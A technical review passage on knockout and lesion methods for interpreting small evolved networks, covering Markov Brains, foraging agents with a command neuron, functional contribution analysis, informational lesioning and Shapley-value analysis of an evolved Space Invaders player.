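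The same problem affects other counts from single deletions. For example, *Can Transfer Entropy Infer Information Flow in Neuronal Circuits for Cognitive Processing?* reports averages of 5.23 essential gates in motion detectors and 7.13 in sound-locating networks. Deleting gates two at a time would expose redundant pairs, and a network of 17 gates has only 136 pairs to test.

Edlund and colleagues instead knocked out each entry in the gates' probability tables. The genome stores each entry as a whole number a between 0 and 255, and the probability of the corresponding output is (1 + a) divided by the sum of (1 + a) over the row. For each knockout, they changed a to 0 or to 255.

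Even this small intervention requires choosing a replacement value, and its effect depends on the rest of the row. Suppose a gate has one output, and one row has the number 250 for output 0 and 3 for output 1. The gate then outputs 1 with probability 4/255, or about 2 per cent. Raising the 3 to 255 increases that probability to only 256/507, or about 50 per cent. Leaving the 3 unchanged and lowering the 250 to 0 increases it to 4/5.

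Adding 1 to every number also means no probability is zero, so a gate with a single output errs at least once in 257 updates on average. This randomness is why even a controller the researchers wrote by hand reached only 93 per cent.

Changing entries can expose a redundant gate that deletion misses, because the network combines gate outputs with OR. Suppose both gates of a pair write to the same state. Deleting one has the same effect on that state as making it always write 0. A 0 doesn't change the result of an OR, and the other gate still writes every 1. But if a changed entry makes one gate write 1 where it should write 0, the other gate cannot cancel the error. Deleting the gate corresponds to holding M1 at 0 in the three-node network, and changing the entry corresponds to holding it at 1.

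A gate isn't necessarily useful just because changing one of its entries harms the agent, though. A gate that always writes 0 to node 9 contributes nothing, but making it write 1 could still send the agent the wrong way. Edlund and colleagues therefore used both the knockout scores and the distribution of inputs each gate received to work out what a gate did. The distribution shows which rows of its table the gate uses.

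### Where the rule fails

The three-node network computes T as C AND (M1 OR M2). Holding C at 0 does harm but holding it at 1 does not, so the rule of Edlund and colleagues correctly classifies C as a fixed value. Holding M1 at 1 does harm but holding it at 0 does not, so the rule wrongly classifies M1 as a fixed value too, although M1 changes whenever T does. It misclassifies M2 in the same way. An experimenter who relied on the rule would conclude that none of the three nodes carries information, even though the output matches T in every trial.

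The rule fails here because M2 is a backup for M1 and 0 is the neutral value for the OR gate that joins them. Disabling M2 first can correct the result, but whether it does depends on the value M2 is held at. If M2 is held at 0, accuracy is 1 while M1 works normally, 3/4 with M1 held at 0, and 1/4 with M1 held at 1, so both knockouts of M1 reduce accuracy. If M2 is held at 1, the output is 1 in every trial and knocking out M1 has no further effect.

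Evolved networks may well meet the conditions for this error. In the networks of Edlund and colleagues, an OR combines the outputs of any gates that write to the same state, and the best network contains redundant gates. The error can make a state that carries information look fixed, but it cannot make a fixed state look like a memory. It therefore casts doubt only on states that the rule identifies as fixed values, not on the role of node 9.

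### What a recording adds

An experimenter can avoid this mistake by recording the states of the intact network while it performs the task. In the three-node network, the recording would show that C never changes and that M1 follows T.

Velez and Clune (2017), in *Diffusion-based neuromodulation can eliminate catastrophic forgetting in simple neural networks*, combined recordings with knockouts in this way. They evolved networks that learned which foods were nutritious in summer and which in winter. After recording every node's activity, they started at an output and worked backwards. At each node they tried removing every combination of incoming connections, and kept the smallest set of connections that reproduced the recorded activity closely enough. In one example, a node needed none of its incoming connections, which suggested that it supplied a constant. They confirmed this from the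 recordings alone, by treating any node whose activity had a variance below one billionth as a constant.

A recording cannot show whether the network uses what a state contains. If the three-node network had another copy of T that no gate read, that copy's recording would be identical to those of M1 and M2. Bohm, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2021), in *Information Fragmentation, Encryption and Information Flow in Complex Biological Networks*, found a similar ambiguity in a Markov Brain that had evolved to catch some falling blocks and avoid others. Late in each trial, they could perfectly predict one memory node's next value from two particular nodes plus either a sensor or another memory node. The wiring allowed both explanations, so it did not show whether the sensor or the other memory node was the cause.

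Recording one state at a time can also miss a state that matters. Bohm and colleagues evolved other Brains to repeat bits they had received up to eight steps earlier. In one of these Brains, an output is the XOR of two memory nodes. Neither node alone is statistically related to the output, but together they determine it. Forcing one node to 0 makes the output copy the other node, and forcing it to 1 makes the output the opposite of the other node. In both cases the output is right only half of the time. Both knockouts therefore do harm, and the rule of Edlund and colleagues correctly identifies the node as one that matters, while a comparison of single recordings would miss it.

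Inferring a whole network's connections from recordings is harder still. *Can Transfer Entropy Infer Information Flow in Neuronal Circuits for Cognitive Processing?* tested transfer entropy, which measures how much one node's past helps to predict another node's future. The recordings were free of noise and covered every node and every possible input. On average, the measure identified 13.1 real influences between nodes and 15.2 false ones in the motion detectors, and 21.5 real and 34.4 false in the networks that located sounds.

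Recording a state shows whether it varies, while knocking it out shows whether forcing it to zero or to one does harm. The two methods are most informative when their results conflict. If a state varies but only one of its two knockouts does harm, it may have a backup, and the experimenter should repeat the test with other states disabled.

### Inert nodes and wiring diagrams

In *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks*, Marstaller, Hintze and Adami used a related test to find nodes that do nothing. They evolved Markov Brains with 16 nodes to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. They then forced the input of each node to 0 and then to 1, and called the node inert if neither change affected the score. The gates were deterministic and each network was tested on all 80 possible starting conditions, so random variation could not hide a small effect, although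 it could in the maze, where the best network's score had a margin of 0.7 percentage points.

Edlund and colleagues also regarded a node as inert if no gate ever wrote to it, since it would always stay at 0. This rule can disagree with the knockout test. If an OR gate reads such a node, forcing the node to 1 makes the gate output 1 every time, which may well lower the score. The node is then not inert by the knockout test, but their rule still counts it as inert because its value is fixed, even though the network relies on that value.

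The knockout test can also classify a node as inert when the node carries essential information. Suppose a network stores three copies of T and outputs whichever value at least two of them have. Forcing any one copy to 0 or to 1 does not change the output, because the other two still form a majority. The test therefore classifies all three copies as inert, even though the network could not output T without them.

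After removing inert nodes, Marstaller and colleagues drew a causal diagram of a network that solved the task perfectly, with an arrow wherever a gate connected one node to another. They warn that such a diagram "does not reveal *how* function is achieved", because each arrow can stand for a different computation. They therefore recorded how the network's states followed from one another in a table and used software to convert it into logical rules. The rule for node 6, for example, is:

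node 6 at the next update = (NOT node 4) AND (sensor 0 OR node 6)

Node 6 is a one-bit memory with a reset. It switches on when sensor 0 detects a block, then keeps itself on until node 4 switches it off. The diagram shows only three arrows leading to node 6, from sensor 0, node 4 and node 6 itself. Any of the 218 logical functions that depend on all three inputs would give the same arrows.

The rule also predicts that if node 4 were knocked out by holding it at 1, node 6 could never switch on, and that if node 4 were held at 0, node 6 would stay on permanently after the first detection. The final score might fall by the same amount in both cases, although the first knockout prevents the memory from forming and the second prevents it from being cleared.

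The full set of rules for this network covers eight nodes, and some rules combine five inputs. Marstaller and colleagues note that finding the shortest possible set is probably computationally intractable.

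## Foraging agents: many lesions at once, and lesions as noise

To test whether one part backs up another, an experimenter has to knock out several parts together. The number of combinations doubles with every node, from 1,024 in a network of ten nodes to more than a million in a network of twenty. Around 2000, Ranit Aharonov-Barki, Isaac Meilijson, Eytan Ruppin and later Alon Keinan developed methods that measure a sample of the combinations and predict the rest. They worked on evolved networks that control foraging agents, and they called knockouts "lesions". They also found that the results depended strongly on how a lesion disrupted a neuron's activity.

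### The command neuron

*Emergence of Memory-Driven Command Neurons in Evolved Artificial Agents* (Aharonov-Barki, Beker and Ruppin, 1999) describes agents that live for 150 steps on a walled grid of 30 by 30 cells. The grid contains 250 randomly scattered pieces of poison, and 30 pieces of food lie in a zone of 10 by 10 cells in one corner. An agent's fitness is the difference between the amounts of food and poison it eats, divided by 30. The agent senses its own cell and the three cells ahead, but these sensors do not distinguish food from poison. A smell sensor distinguishes them only in the agent's own cell, and gives random readings if that cell is empty. The agent must stay still for a step to eat.

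The networks that control the agents have 15 to 50 neurons. Each neuron except the sensors receives input from every neuron, including itself, and outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. The weights evolved over 10,000 to 30,000 generations.

Successful agents alternate between two modes. When exploring, an agent moves in straight lines and ignores anything to its left or right. When grazing, it turns to inspect nearby items and stays within a small area. A single neuron switches between the modes. The agent explores while this neuron is active and grazes while it is silent. The researchers call it a command neuron, after the neurons that trigger whole patterns of behaviour in crayfish, sea slugs and other animals.

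They held the command neuron at 1 and at 0 in two agents, one of which also had a sensor for its position on the grid. The table gives averages over 2,000 lifetimes.

| Agent | Command neuron | Steps to reach the food zone | Steps to return after leaving it | Turns towards items at its side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No position sensor | Intact | 55.7 | 24.2 | 22.5% |
| | Held at 1 | 53.5 | 93.7 | 17.1% |
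| | Held at 0 | 113.8 | 15.2 | 30.1% |
| Position sensor | Intact | 45.4 | 13.5 | 23.0% |
| | Held at 1 | 44.0 | 53.5 | 4.9% |
| | Held at 0 | 105.2 | 12.5 | 37.7% |

With the neuron held at 1, both agents find the food zone about as quickly as before but take about four times as long to return after leaving it. With the neuron held at 0, they take at least twice as long to find the zone but return slightly sooner than the intact agents. Each constant preserves one mode and removes the other. A single fitness score would show that both constants lower fitness, which by the rule of Edlund and colleagues means that the neuron stores or processes information. It would not show which behaviour depends on which value.

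The two agents respond similarly to the knockout even though different things drive their command neurons. In the agent with a position sensor, the neuron's activity depends on location. When the researchers moved the food zone, the neuron still fell silent in the old corner, and fitness dropped to nearly zero. In the other agent, eating silences the neuron, which becomes active again some steps later, so the area in which it was silent moved with the food. Holding a neuron at a constant overrides whatever normally drives it, so the knockout reveals only what the neuron controls.

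To test their account of the second agent, the researchers replaced the command neuron's state with the output of a simple random model. Eating sets the model's output to 0. At each later step, the output returns to 1 with probability p if the agent senses a wall, and with probability q otherwise. The rest of the network ran normally. The best setting, p = 0.8 and q = 0.1, gave a fitness of 0.39, compared with 0.42 for the best evolved agent. An agent that always moves in straight lines, or always inspects every item, scores close to zero. The network therefore mostly needs a signal from its command neuron that depends on the last meal and on nearby walls. Fixing the neuron's state at a constant could not have shown this, because a constant removes the signal without supplying a hypothetical replacement.

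### Neurons that an average leaves in place

In one agent without a position sensor, the researchers also held each interneuron (a neuron that is neither a sensor nor a motor neuron) at its average activity. Fitness fell significantly only when they did this to the command neuron.

Most of the other interneurons nevertheless have two roles. They supply a steady input that shifts how easily other neurons fire, and their irregular joint activity eventually pushes the silent command neuron back over its threshold. Holding one interneuron at its average reveals neither role. Its steady input remains, since these neurons compute weighted sums, and the other interneurons still provide the irregular activity. Holding all these interneurons at their averages together would remove that activity, and Aharonov-Barki and colleagues warn that a single constant input could not replace them in the real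 network.

When the food zone was in the middle of the grid, some evolved agents also appeared to switch between modes, but no single command neuron was responsible for the switch. Understanding such a network requires lesioning several neurons at once.

### The Performance Prediction Algorithm

Aharonov-Barki, Meilijson and Ruppin, in *Who Does What?*, published in 2000, describe a method for learning from a sample of such lesions. Their Performance Prediction Algorithm gives every neuron a number, its contribution, and chooses these numbers so that they predict how well the network performs after any combination of lesions. It uses four quantities:

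- The lesion vector m has one entry per neuron, which is 0 if the neuron is lesioned and 1 if it is intact.
- The measured performance pₘ is the network's performance with that combination of lesions, divided by its intact performance.
- The contribution vector c has one entry per neuron, and the absolute values of its entries add up to 1.
- The prediction function f is smooth and never decreases.

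The product m·c is the sum of the contributions of all intact neurons, and f converts this sum into a predicted performance. The best c and f are those that minimize the average squared error over all 2ᴺ combinations of lesions in a network of N neurons:

E = (1/2ᴺ) Σₘ [f(m·c) − pₘ]²

In practice, the experimenter measures a small training set of combinations and minimizes the error on those. Finding c and f together is difficult, but each is easy to fit if the other is known, so the algorithm alternates between them:

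1. It starts with random contributions.
2. With c fixed, it computes m·c for each lesion in the training set and fits f to the measured performances. It first finds the best-fitting function that never decreases, a procedure called isotonic regression, and then smooths the result.
3. With f fixed, it adjusts c to reduce the error, in the same way as one would train the weights of a single artificial neuron whose input is m and whose output is f(m·c). It then rescales c.
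4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the error stops improving or it reaches a maximum number of rounds.

The function f lets the algorithm represent redundancy. When lesions hold nodes at 0 in the three-node network, which computes C AND (M1 OR M2), the algorithm can assign contributions of 1/2 to C and 1/4 each to M1 and M2. Losing M1 then leaves a sum of 3/4, while losing C, or both M1 and M2, leaves 1/2. If f is 3/4 for sums up to 1/2 and 1 for sums of 3/4 or more, with a smooth rise between them, it exactly predicts the accuracy after all eight combinations of lesions.

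Other contributions fit the data equally well. If M1 and M2 receive equal shares, C's contribution can be anything between 1/3 and 1, given a suitable f. If a lesion holds a node at 1 instead, C's contribution has to be below 1/3. The measurements therefore determine only a range for C, which depends on the replacement value.

When a fair coin sets the value of each lesioned neuron, no set of contributions fits the accuracies. Lesioning C in the intact network lowers accuracy from 1 to 7/8, so C's contribution must be positive. Lesioning M1 lowers accuracy to 5/8, but lesioning C as well raises it to 11/16, because a random C blocks some of the false 1s that a random M1 produces. Since f never decreases, this would require C's contribution to be negative. The algorithm assumes that lesioning a given neuron always changes performance in the same direction, and whether a network meets that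 assumption can depend on the replacement value.

### Tests on built and evolved networks

Aharonov-Barki and colleagues first tried the algorithm on a network of ten neurons they had built to make simpler methods give wrong results. Neurons 1 to 6 are normally active without any input, and they measured the network's performance by the activity of neuron 10. Some neurons back each other up. Neuron 10 feeds back into the network, and neurons 2 and 3 together put neuron 8 into a state where it can respond to its input.

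They compared three measures of each neuron's importance. The correlation between activity and performance was high for neuron 9, which has no effect on performance. Lesioning each neuron alone did not reveal the importance of neurons 4, 5 and 6, because they are redundant. The Performance Prediction Algorithm identified the importance of these three neurons and even the slight effect of the feedback from neuron 10.

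The algorithm needed only 64 of the 1,024 combinations. These were either light, with up to a 20 per cent chance of lesioning each neuron, or heavy, with a chance above 90 per cent. After ten rounds of fitting, the researchers tested the predictions on 230 combinations ranging from no damage to complete damage. The correlation between predicted and measured performance was 0.9978.

They then applied the algorithm to three evolved foraging networks, and tested it on 100 combinations for each:

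| Network | Correlation of predicted and measured performance | Localization |
|---|---|---|
| With position sensor | 0.9999 | 0.56 |
| Relies on motor feedback (first) | 0.9922 | 0.35 |
| Relies on motor feedback (second) | 0.9967 | 0.47 |

The command neuron had a high contribution in all three networks. The motor neurons had contributions close to zero in the first network, but the algorithm identified them as important in the other two, where they feed back signals that the memory needs. The researchers had already reached the same conclusions about these networks by other means.

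To isolate this feedback, they disconnected motor neurons from the rest of the network but let them keep driving the agent, as in the read knockouts of Edlund and colleagues.

The last column of the table, localization, measures how unevenly the contributions are spread. It is the standard deviation of the contributions divided by its largest possible value for N neurons, √((N − 1)/N²). A value of 0 means that all neurons contribute equally, and 1 means that a single neuron makes the whole contribution. If the contributions are not fully determined, localization may not be either. In the three-node network with lesions that hold nodes at 0, C's contribution can lie anywhere between 1/3 and 1, so localization can take any value between 0 and 1.

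The high correlations show that the algorithm predicts the effects of new combinations of the same kind of lesion, but another kind could yield different contributions. In the hand-built network, for example, neurons 1 to 6 are normally always at 1, like C in the three-node network. If lesions replaced each neuron's state with its average, all six would appear to contribute nothing.

### From cut connections to random firing

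The group developed the algorithm into functional contribution analysis. In *Localization of Function via Lesion Analysis*, Aharonov-Barki, Segev and colleagues (2003) report that it gave stable contributions and predicted the effects of multiple lesions significantly better than single lesions did. They also applied it to individual connections to outline a network's "backbone", the connections that mainly carry its function.

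Ruppin (2001) reports in *Evolutionary Autonomous Agents* that more complex evolved networks could not be described accurately by one contribution per neuron. Precise prediction also required contributions for certain combinations of neurons, because the effect of losing one neuron can depend on whether another has already been lost. For example, if lesions hold the inputs of an XOR gate at 0, losing one input can reverse the gate's output, and losing the other as well can restore it.

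Ruppin also notes that an experimenter can lesion a neuron by removing it, cutting all its incoming connections, or cutting all its outgoing connections. At the time, functional contribution analysis assumed that the outgoing connections were cut. This has the same effect on other neurons as holding the neuron at 0, and the same is true of genes in the networks of Boldhaus and colleagues.

The group later used a different method, stochastic lesioning. In *Neural Processing of Counting in Evolved Spiking and McCulloch-Pitts Agents*, Saggie-Wexler, Keinan and Ruppin make a lesioned neuron fire at random, with the same average frequency as in the intact network. They lesion a connection similarly, by randomizing the signal it carries, much as Janzing and colleagues feed random values into a cut wire.

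The two methods can assign very different contributions to the same neuron. Suppose a neuron is active in a fraction r of steps and has a connection of weight w to another neuron. Cutting the connection lowers the second neuron's average input by w × r. Random firing leaves that average unchanged and removes only the timing of the signal. If the neuron is always active, r is 1 and random firing has no effect. Neurons that mainly supply a steady input, such as the interneurons that maintained the foraging agent's thresholds, should therefore have smaller contributions under stochastic lesioning than under cutting.

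Stochastic lesioning breaks the link between a neuron's signal and its causes, but it also changes how long the neuron stays in each state. The command neuron normally stays in one state for several steps, and in one agent its silent periods after eating lasted 4.74 steps on average. If such a neuron instead fired at random in 70 per cent of steps, its silent periods would last only 1/0.7, or about 1.4, steps on average, and the agent would keep switching between exploring and grazing. Replaying the neuron's states from another lifetime would also separate them from the agent's current situation, but would keep the silent periods at their normal length.

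The choice of lesion also affects conclusions about whole networks. Saggie-Wexler and colleagues studied agents that had to stand on a piece of food for a fixed number of steps before eating it. They found that the longer the agents had to wait, the more evenly their networks spread the task over the neurons. They measured each neuron's contribution with stochastic lesions, so the finding concerns varying signals and largely leaves out neurons that supply a constant.

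### Lesions as a noisy channel

The group confirmed in its own analyses that both the contributions and the accuracy of the predictions depended strongly on how the researchers disrupted the activity of lesioned neurons. In response, they proposed informational lesioning, which treats a lesion as a noisy channel, meaning one that sometimes changes a message on its way from sender to receiver. Here the message is the lesioned neuron's state, and the receivers are the neurons that take it as input. The experimenter can adjust the amount of noise, called the lesioning level, from large to arbitrarily small.

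They report three findings from using these lesions with functional contribution analysis:

- Lower lesioning levels allowed more accurate predictions.
- Very small levels could reveal long-term effects of a neuron on how the network functions.
- As the level decreased, the contributions tended towards limit values, which the researchers interpret as each neuron's importance in the intact, normally functioning network.

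A simple channel of this kind helps explain the first finding. Suppose in each trial a lesioned node passes on its true state with probability 1 − ε, and otherwise passes on the result of a fair coin toss. At ε = 1, this is the coin-toss lesion from the three-node network. No contributions could fit it, because lesioning C lowered accuracy in some combinations and raised it in others. When ε is below about 0.35, lesioning C lowers accuracy whatever else is lesioned, so the contradiction disappears.

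More generally, small lesions rarely interfere with each other. If lesioning node i alone at full strength reduces accuracy by dᵢ, then lesioning several nodes together at a low strength ε reduces it by approximately ε times the sum of their dᵢ. The error in this estimate is of order ε², so it shrinks faster than the effect as ε decreases. When ε is small, the individual dᵢ are therefore almost enough to predict the effect of lesioning any combination of nodes.

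The second finding makes sense because the command neuron has a memory. Its strong connection to itself keeps it active once it has become active. If noise switches it on for a single step during grazing, it can stay on and end the grazing period early, so one error affects many later steps. A complete stochastic lesion replaces the neuron's state at every step, including the signal it sends to itself. An error therefore cannot persist, and the experimenter cannot see what a single disturbance would have done.

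### Whether a small disturbance measures the same thing as removal

Unlike many complete knockouts, a small amount of noise leaves the rest of the network in its usual states most of the time. The limit values therefore measure how sensitive the working network is to errors in each neuron, but not necessarily what it would lose without that neuron.

Redundant nodes show the difference. Suppose the noise in the three-node network can only turn a 1 into a 0, with probability ε. Lesioning C reduces accuracy by ε/4, because the output is wrong whenever C drops out in a trial with T = 1. Lesioning M1 and M2 together reduces accuracy by only ε²/4, because both must drop out in such a trial to cause an error. The two losses are equal at ε = 1. At ε = 0.01, the loss from C is 0.0025 and the loss from M1 and M2 is 0.000025, a hundred times smaller.

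As ε approaches 0, C would therefore receive all the credit and the two copies of T none. This is the right answer if the question is which errors would disturb the working network. But the network cannot report T without at least one of the copies, and lesions of several neurons at once were meant to reveal this kind of dependence. Small lesions suppress the interactions between lesions that make prediction difficult, but those interactions are also the evidence of redundancy.

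Reducing the noise also doesn't remove the need to choose a replacement value. If the noise in the same network can only turn a 0 into a 1, lesioning C has no effect at any noise level, while lesioning M1 reduces accuracy by 3ε/4, so C now receives no credit. Contributions that settle as the noise level decreases no longer depend on the size of the lesion, but they may still depend on its kind, because each kind of noise leads to its own limit values. If the experimenter knows which errors a neuron is likely to make, using those errors as the noise would give the limit a practical interpretation.

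The effects of small lesions are also harder to measure. In the foraging study of 1999, even an average over 5,000 lifetimes had a standard deviation of up to 0.5 per cent of fitness, or about 0.002 for an agent that scores 0.42. If a complete lesion lowered fitness by 0.1 and the effect shrank in proportion to the lesion level, a 1 per cent lesion would lower fitness by only 0.001. Reducing the standard deviation to a quarter would take sixteen times as many lifetimes.

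### Removing one property of a neuron

An experimenter can also make a lesion smaller by removing only one property of a neuron. Saggie, Keinan and Ruppin (2004), in *Spikes that count*, did this with agents that had to wait on a piece of food for exactly K steps before eating. Each neuron in these networks has a voltage and fires when the voltage exceeds a threshold. After firing, the voltage returns to 0. Otherwise, a fraction of it carries over to the next step:

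new voltage = μ × old voltage + current input

The memory factor μ lies between 0 and 1 and evolves separately for each neuron. A neuron with a high μ can accumulate input over several steps before it fires, which is useful for counting. Setting μ to 0 turns the neuron into an ordinary one that responds only to its current input. Zero has an exact meaning as a replacement value here, because it removes the neuron's own memory and leaves its connections and threshold unchanged.

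Saggie and colleagues compared lesions of the memory factor with lesions of whole neurons. They calculated contributions with Shapley values, which Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues had applied to networks in *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks* (2004). In an agent that waited five steps, neurons 1, 4, 9 and 10 were important when whole neurons were lesioned, but only neurons 1 and 10 were important when the memory factor was lesioned. Neurons 4 and 9 therefore matter for something other than their ability to accumulate input.

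The researchers also measured how often the memory factor changed whether a neuron fired. In the same agent, neuron 5's memory factor often did, but removing it had almost no effect on fitness. In an agent that waited seven steps, neuron 7's memory factor changed the neuron's firing in only about 3 per cent of steps. The agent was counting during those steps, and without that memory factor it could not eat at all.

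## An evolved Space Invaders player: nodes, connections and combinations

In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) studied a small evolved network that plays the arcade game Space Invaders. Knocking out one of its nodes, together with all 11 of the node's connections, hardly changed the score, but cutting one of those 11 connections on its own did more damage than any other single knockout. An experimenter who tests individual connections only when knocking out their node changes the network's behaviour would have missed this effect.

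### The network and its knockouts

In Space Invaders, the player moves along the bottom of the screen, shoots at descending aliens and dodges their shots. A separate network compresses each frame into six numbers. The evolved network receives these numbers for two frames at a time, since one frame does not show which way a shot is travelling. Of its 19 nodes, twelve are inputs, which have negative labels, and six are outputs, one for each available action. The agent takes the action whose output node is most active.

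Fakhar and Hilgetag evolved the network with NEAT, an algorithm that adds and removes nodes and connections as well as changing their weights. In their set-up, evolution also chose how each node combines its inputs. They ran the algorithm 32 times, with 128 networks per generation, and kept the network that had reached the highest score, 1,300. Its average score was 337. Random play scores 148 on average and a human player 1,652. The network scored 175 when it received noise instead of the game, and 129 when its connection weights were shuffled.

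NEAT can switch off a connection without deleting it from the genome, and a later mutation can switch it on again. Fakhar and Hilgetag first removed seven connections that evolution had switched off, which left 51. They then used the same switch to knock out connections, and knocked out a node by disabling all its connections. They tested each knockout in 8,192 games (512 trials of 16 games). The weights stayed fixed, so the network could not adapt to the damage.

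### Why cutting more did less harm

Fakhar and Hilgetag began with one knockout at a time, as an earlier study had done with every transistor of a simulated microprocessor. Among the nodes, knocking out inputs −1 and −9 did the most harm. Knocking out most other nodes made little difference, and the score rose without node 4 or node −5. Among the connections, those from −1 to 4 and from −9 to 2 mattered, as the node results would suggest. But the most harmful cut was to the connection from node 0 to itself, although knocking out node 0 as a whole had almost no effect.

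They explain this as follows:

1. Node 0 stands for "no action". When it is the most active output node, the agent does nothing.
2. Input node −4 drives node 0.
3. The connection from node 0 to itself is inhibitory. It acts as a brake that keeps node 0 quiet, so other actions win, often the one that belongs to node 4.
4. Without the brake, the input from node −4 makes node 0 much more active. Node 4 depends on input node −1, which tends to be less active when node −4 is more active. As node −1's activity declines, node 4's declines too, until node 0 overtakes it and the agent freezes.
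5. If the experimenter also cuts the connection from −4 to 0, nothing drives node 0 any more. The agent no longer needs the brake, and the score recovers.

Cutting only the connection from node −4 to node 0 is harmless for the same reason. Knocking out node 0 is also harmless, because it removes both the input from node −4 and the self-connection that counteracts it. The self-connection is necessary only while node −4 can drive node 0. Fakhar and Hilgetag point out that evolution could have removed the troublesome input, but added the self-connection instead.

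Neuroscientists call such a result a paradoxical lesion effect. The best-known example is the Sprague effect, first described in cats, in which a second lesion partly or completely restores a behaviour that the first one disrupted. One theory attributes it to competition between two brain regions that inhibit each other. The Space Invaders network shows that competition and inhibition are enough to produce a paradoxical effect even if the system cannot adapt to damage. Boldhaus and colleagues found a similar pattern in pairs of genes, where losing either gene was lethal but losing both was harmless.

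Node 4 shows another mismatch between a node and its connections. Cutting its input from node −1 lowers the score, but knocking out the whole node raises it. Node knockouts therefore cannot replace knockouts of individual connections, and cutting one connection can do more harm than knocking out the node.

### Whether zero is neutral for node 0

Fakhar and Hilgetag describe a disabled connection as one that passes zero. For a node that adds its inputs, this is the same as having no connection. But node 0 takes the maximum of its inputs. If the remaining inputs are −2 and −0.5, their maximum is −0.5, and an additional 0 raises it to 0. Zero leaves the maximum unchanged only when at least one remaining input is 0 or higher. A value that never changes the maximum would have to be lower than any input the node can receive.

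The software may have avoided this problem. Fakhar and Hilgetag used the NEAT-Python toolbox. According to its documentation page *Module summaries*, disabled connections do not enter a node's calculation, "even as 0s". If their version worked this way, disabling a connection removed it completely, and they did not need a replacement value. For several of the toolbox's functions, removing an input gives a different result from setting it to 0. For example, the mean of 4 and 2 is 3, but the mean of 4, 2 and 0 is 2.

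The maximum also leaves a gap in the explanation of why the score recovers. In NEAT-Python, a node computes

output = activation(bias + response × aggregation(inputs))

Node 0 takes the maximum of its inputs. Its bias is −0.9, its response is a multiplier, and its activation is a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that rises with its input. According to the explanation, cutting the self-connection makes node 0 more active, and cutting the input from node −4 as well makes it less active again. But removing an input can only lower the maximum or leave it unchanged. Both cuts should therefore move node 0's activity in the same direction, if they change it at all. That direction is down if the response is positive and up if it is negative.

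Passing zeros does not solve this. With a positive response, replacing the self-connection with a 0 makes node 0 more active only if all its inputs were negative. The maximum is then 0, so replacing the input from node −4 with a second 0 changes nothing. With a negative response, the second 0 would have to raise the maximum, but it can't, because the list already contains a 0.

Something else must therefore contribute. Other nodes may respond to node 0 and feed back into it. Alternatively, these two connections may be node 0's only inputs. Cutting both would then leave no numbers to take the maximum of, and the software would give node 0 its default activity for a node without inputs. That default would act as a replacement value, even if the experimenters never chose one.

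The effect of knocking out the whole node certainly depends on this default, because the knockout disables every input. The agent still compares node 0, whose activity is now fixed, with the other output nodes, so "no action" remains available. Since the score hardly changed, this activity was evidently too low for the agent to choose "no action" often.

### Shapley values

Single knockouts did not reveal the importance of the connection from −4 to 0, which matters only when the self-connection is missing. Finding such dependencies requires knocking out connections in combination, but 51 connections have 2⁵¹ combinations, more than 2 × 10¹⁵. Fakhar and Hilgetag used multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis, which Keinan and colleagues had developed for this purpose. It is based on Lloyd Shapley's 1953 rule for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort fairly among the participants.

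The participants here are the parts of the network, and the proceeds are its performance. Let v(S) be the performance when the parts in a set S are intact and all others are knocked out. Imagine starting with every part knocked out and restoring them one by one in a random order. A part's Shapley value is the average change in performance at the moment of its restoration, over all possible orders. For a network of n parts, the value of part i is

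γᵢ = (1/n!) Σ_R [v(Sᵢ(R) ∪ {i}) − v(Sᵢ(R))]

where R runs through all n! orderings and Sᵢ(R) is the set of parts that come before i. Shapley values satisfy three conditions that Fakhar and Hilgetag list as axioms:

- Symmetry: two parts that are functionally interchangeable have the same value.
- Null player: a part that contributes nothing has a value of 0.
- Additivity: the values of all parts add up to the performance of the intact network.

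A further condition is that when a network has more than one measure of performance, the values for the sum of two measures must equal the sum of the values for each. Only Shapley's formula meets all four conditions, so it gives every part a single value, whereas functional contribution analysis could leave a range of contributions that fit the measurements equally well.

The additivity condition, that the values add up to the intact network's score, holds only if the network scores 0 with every part knocked out. Otherwise, the values add up to the difference between those two scores. Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues (2005) include the zero score in their definition in *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments*. Fakhar and Hilgetag interpret a value of 80 as about 23 per cent of the network's score of 337. If the network scored as well as random play with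 every part knocked out, the values would add up to 189, and 80 would be 42 per cent of the total.

### Estimating the values from a sample

Fakhar and Hilgetag randomly drew 1,000 of the 51! possible orderings of the connections, and did the same for the 19 nodes. Each ordering gives one measurement of every part's contribution. They tested around 70,000 combinations, with 16 games each. As a check, they repeated the analysis of the connections while feeding the network noise instead of the game, and no connection made a considerable contribution.

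In a random ordering, a connection is equally likely to return at any of the 51 positions. It returns last in about 20 of the 1,000 orderings, and only those measurements show what the otherwise intact network loses without it. On average, half of the other connections are still missing when it returns. A Shapley value therefore mostly describes a part's effect in heavily damaged networks. It can reveal backups for this reason, but it also gives considerable weight to conditions that never occur in normal play.

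Biologists can rarely test so many combinations. Kaufman and colleagues analysed five yeast genes involved in repairing DNA after ultraviolet radiation. They had measurements for 21 of the 32 combinations of knockouts and used a regression model to predict the rest. RAD18 and REV3 contributed the most. The researchers also reanalysed experiments on eight pairs of sensory neurons in the worm *C. elegans*, with measurements for 31 of 256 combinations. A pair called ASH had a negative Shapley value for finding attractive chemicals, so on average the worms did better without it. But ASH is useful for another behaviour, since other experiments show that it helps the worm avoid toxic chemicals.

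The method previously required knowing, or at least approximating, the network's performance under all combinations of knockouts. *Axiomatic scalable neurocontroller analysis via the Shapley value* adapted the method to evolved agents whose networks are too large for that.

### Two rankings of the same network

The Shapley values differed considerably from the results of single knockouts:

| | Single knockouts | Shapley values |
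|---|---|---|
| Most important nodes | −1 and −9 | 0 |
| Nodes that lower the score | 4 and −5 | −4 |
| Most important connection | 0 to 0 | 0 to 0 |
| Connection from −4 to 0 | Little effect | Large negative value |

Both methods rank the self-connection first, but the connection from −4 to 0 is important only by its Shapley value. That value is negative because the connection freezes the agent in combinations where the self-connection is missing, although it does no harm in the intact network.

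Fakhar and Hilgetag also trace the high value of node 0 to its self-connection. This cannot be the full explanation, because knocking out node 0 never removes the self-connection without also cutting the input from node −4. Since knocking out node 0 alone hardly changes the score, its high value must come from combinations in which other nodes are missing too. In those networks, the fixed activity that replaces node 0 competes with the activity of the remaining output nodes, so node 0's value may depend partly on the fixed activity chosen.

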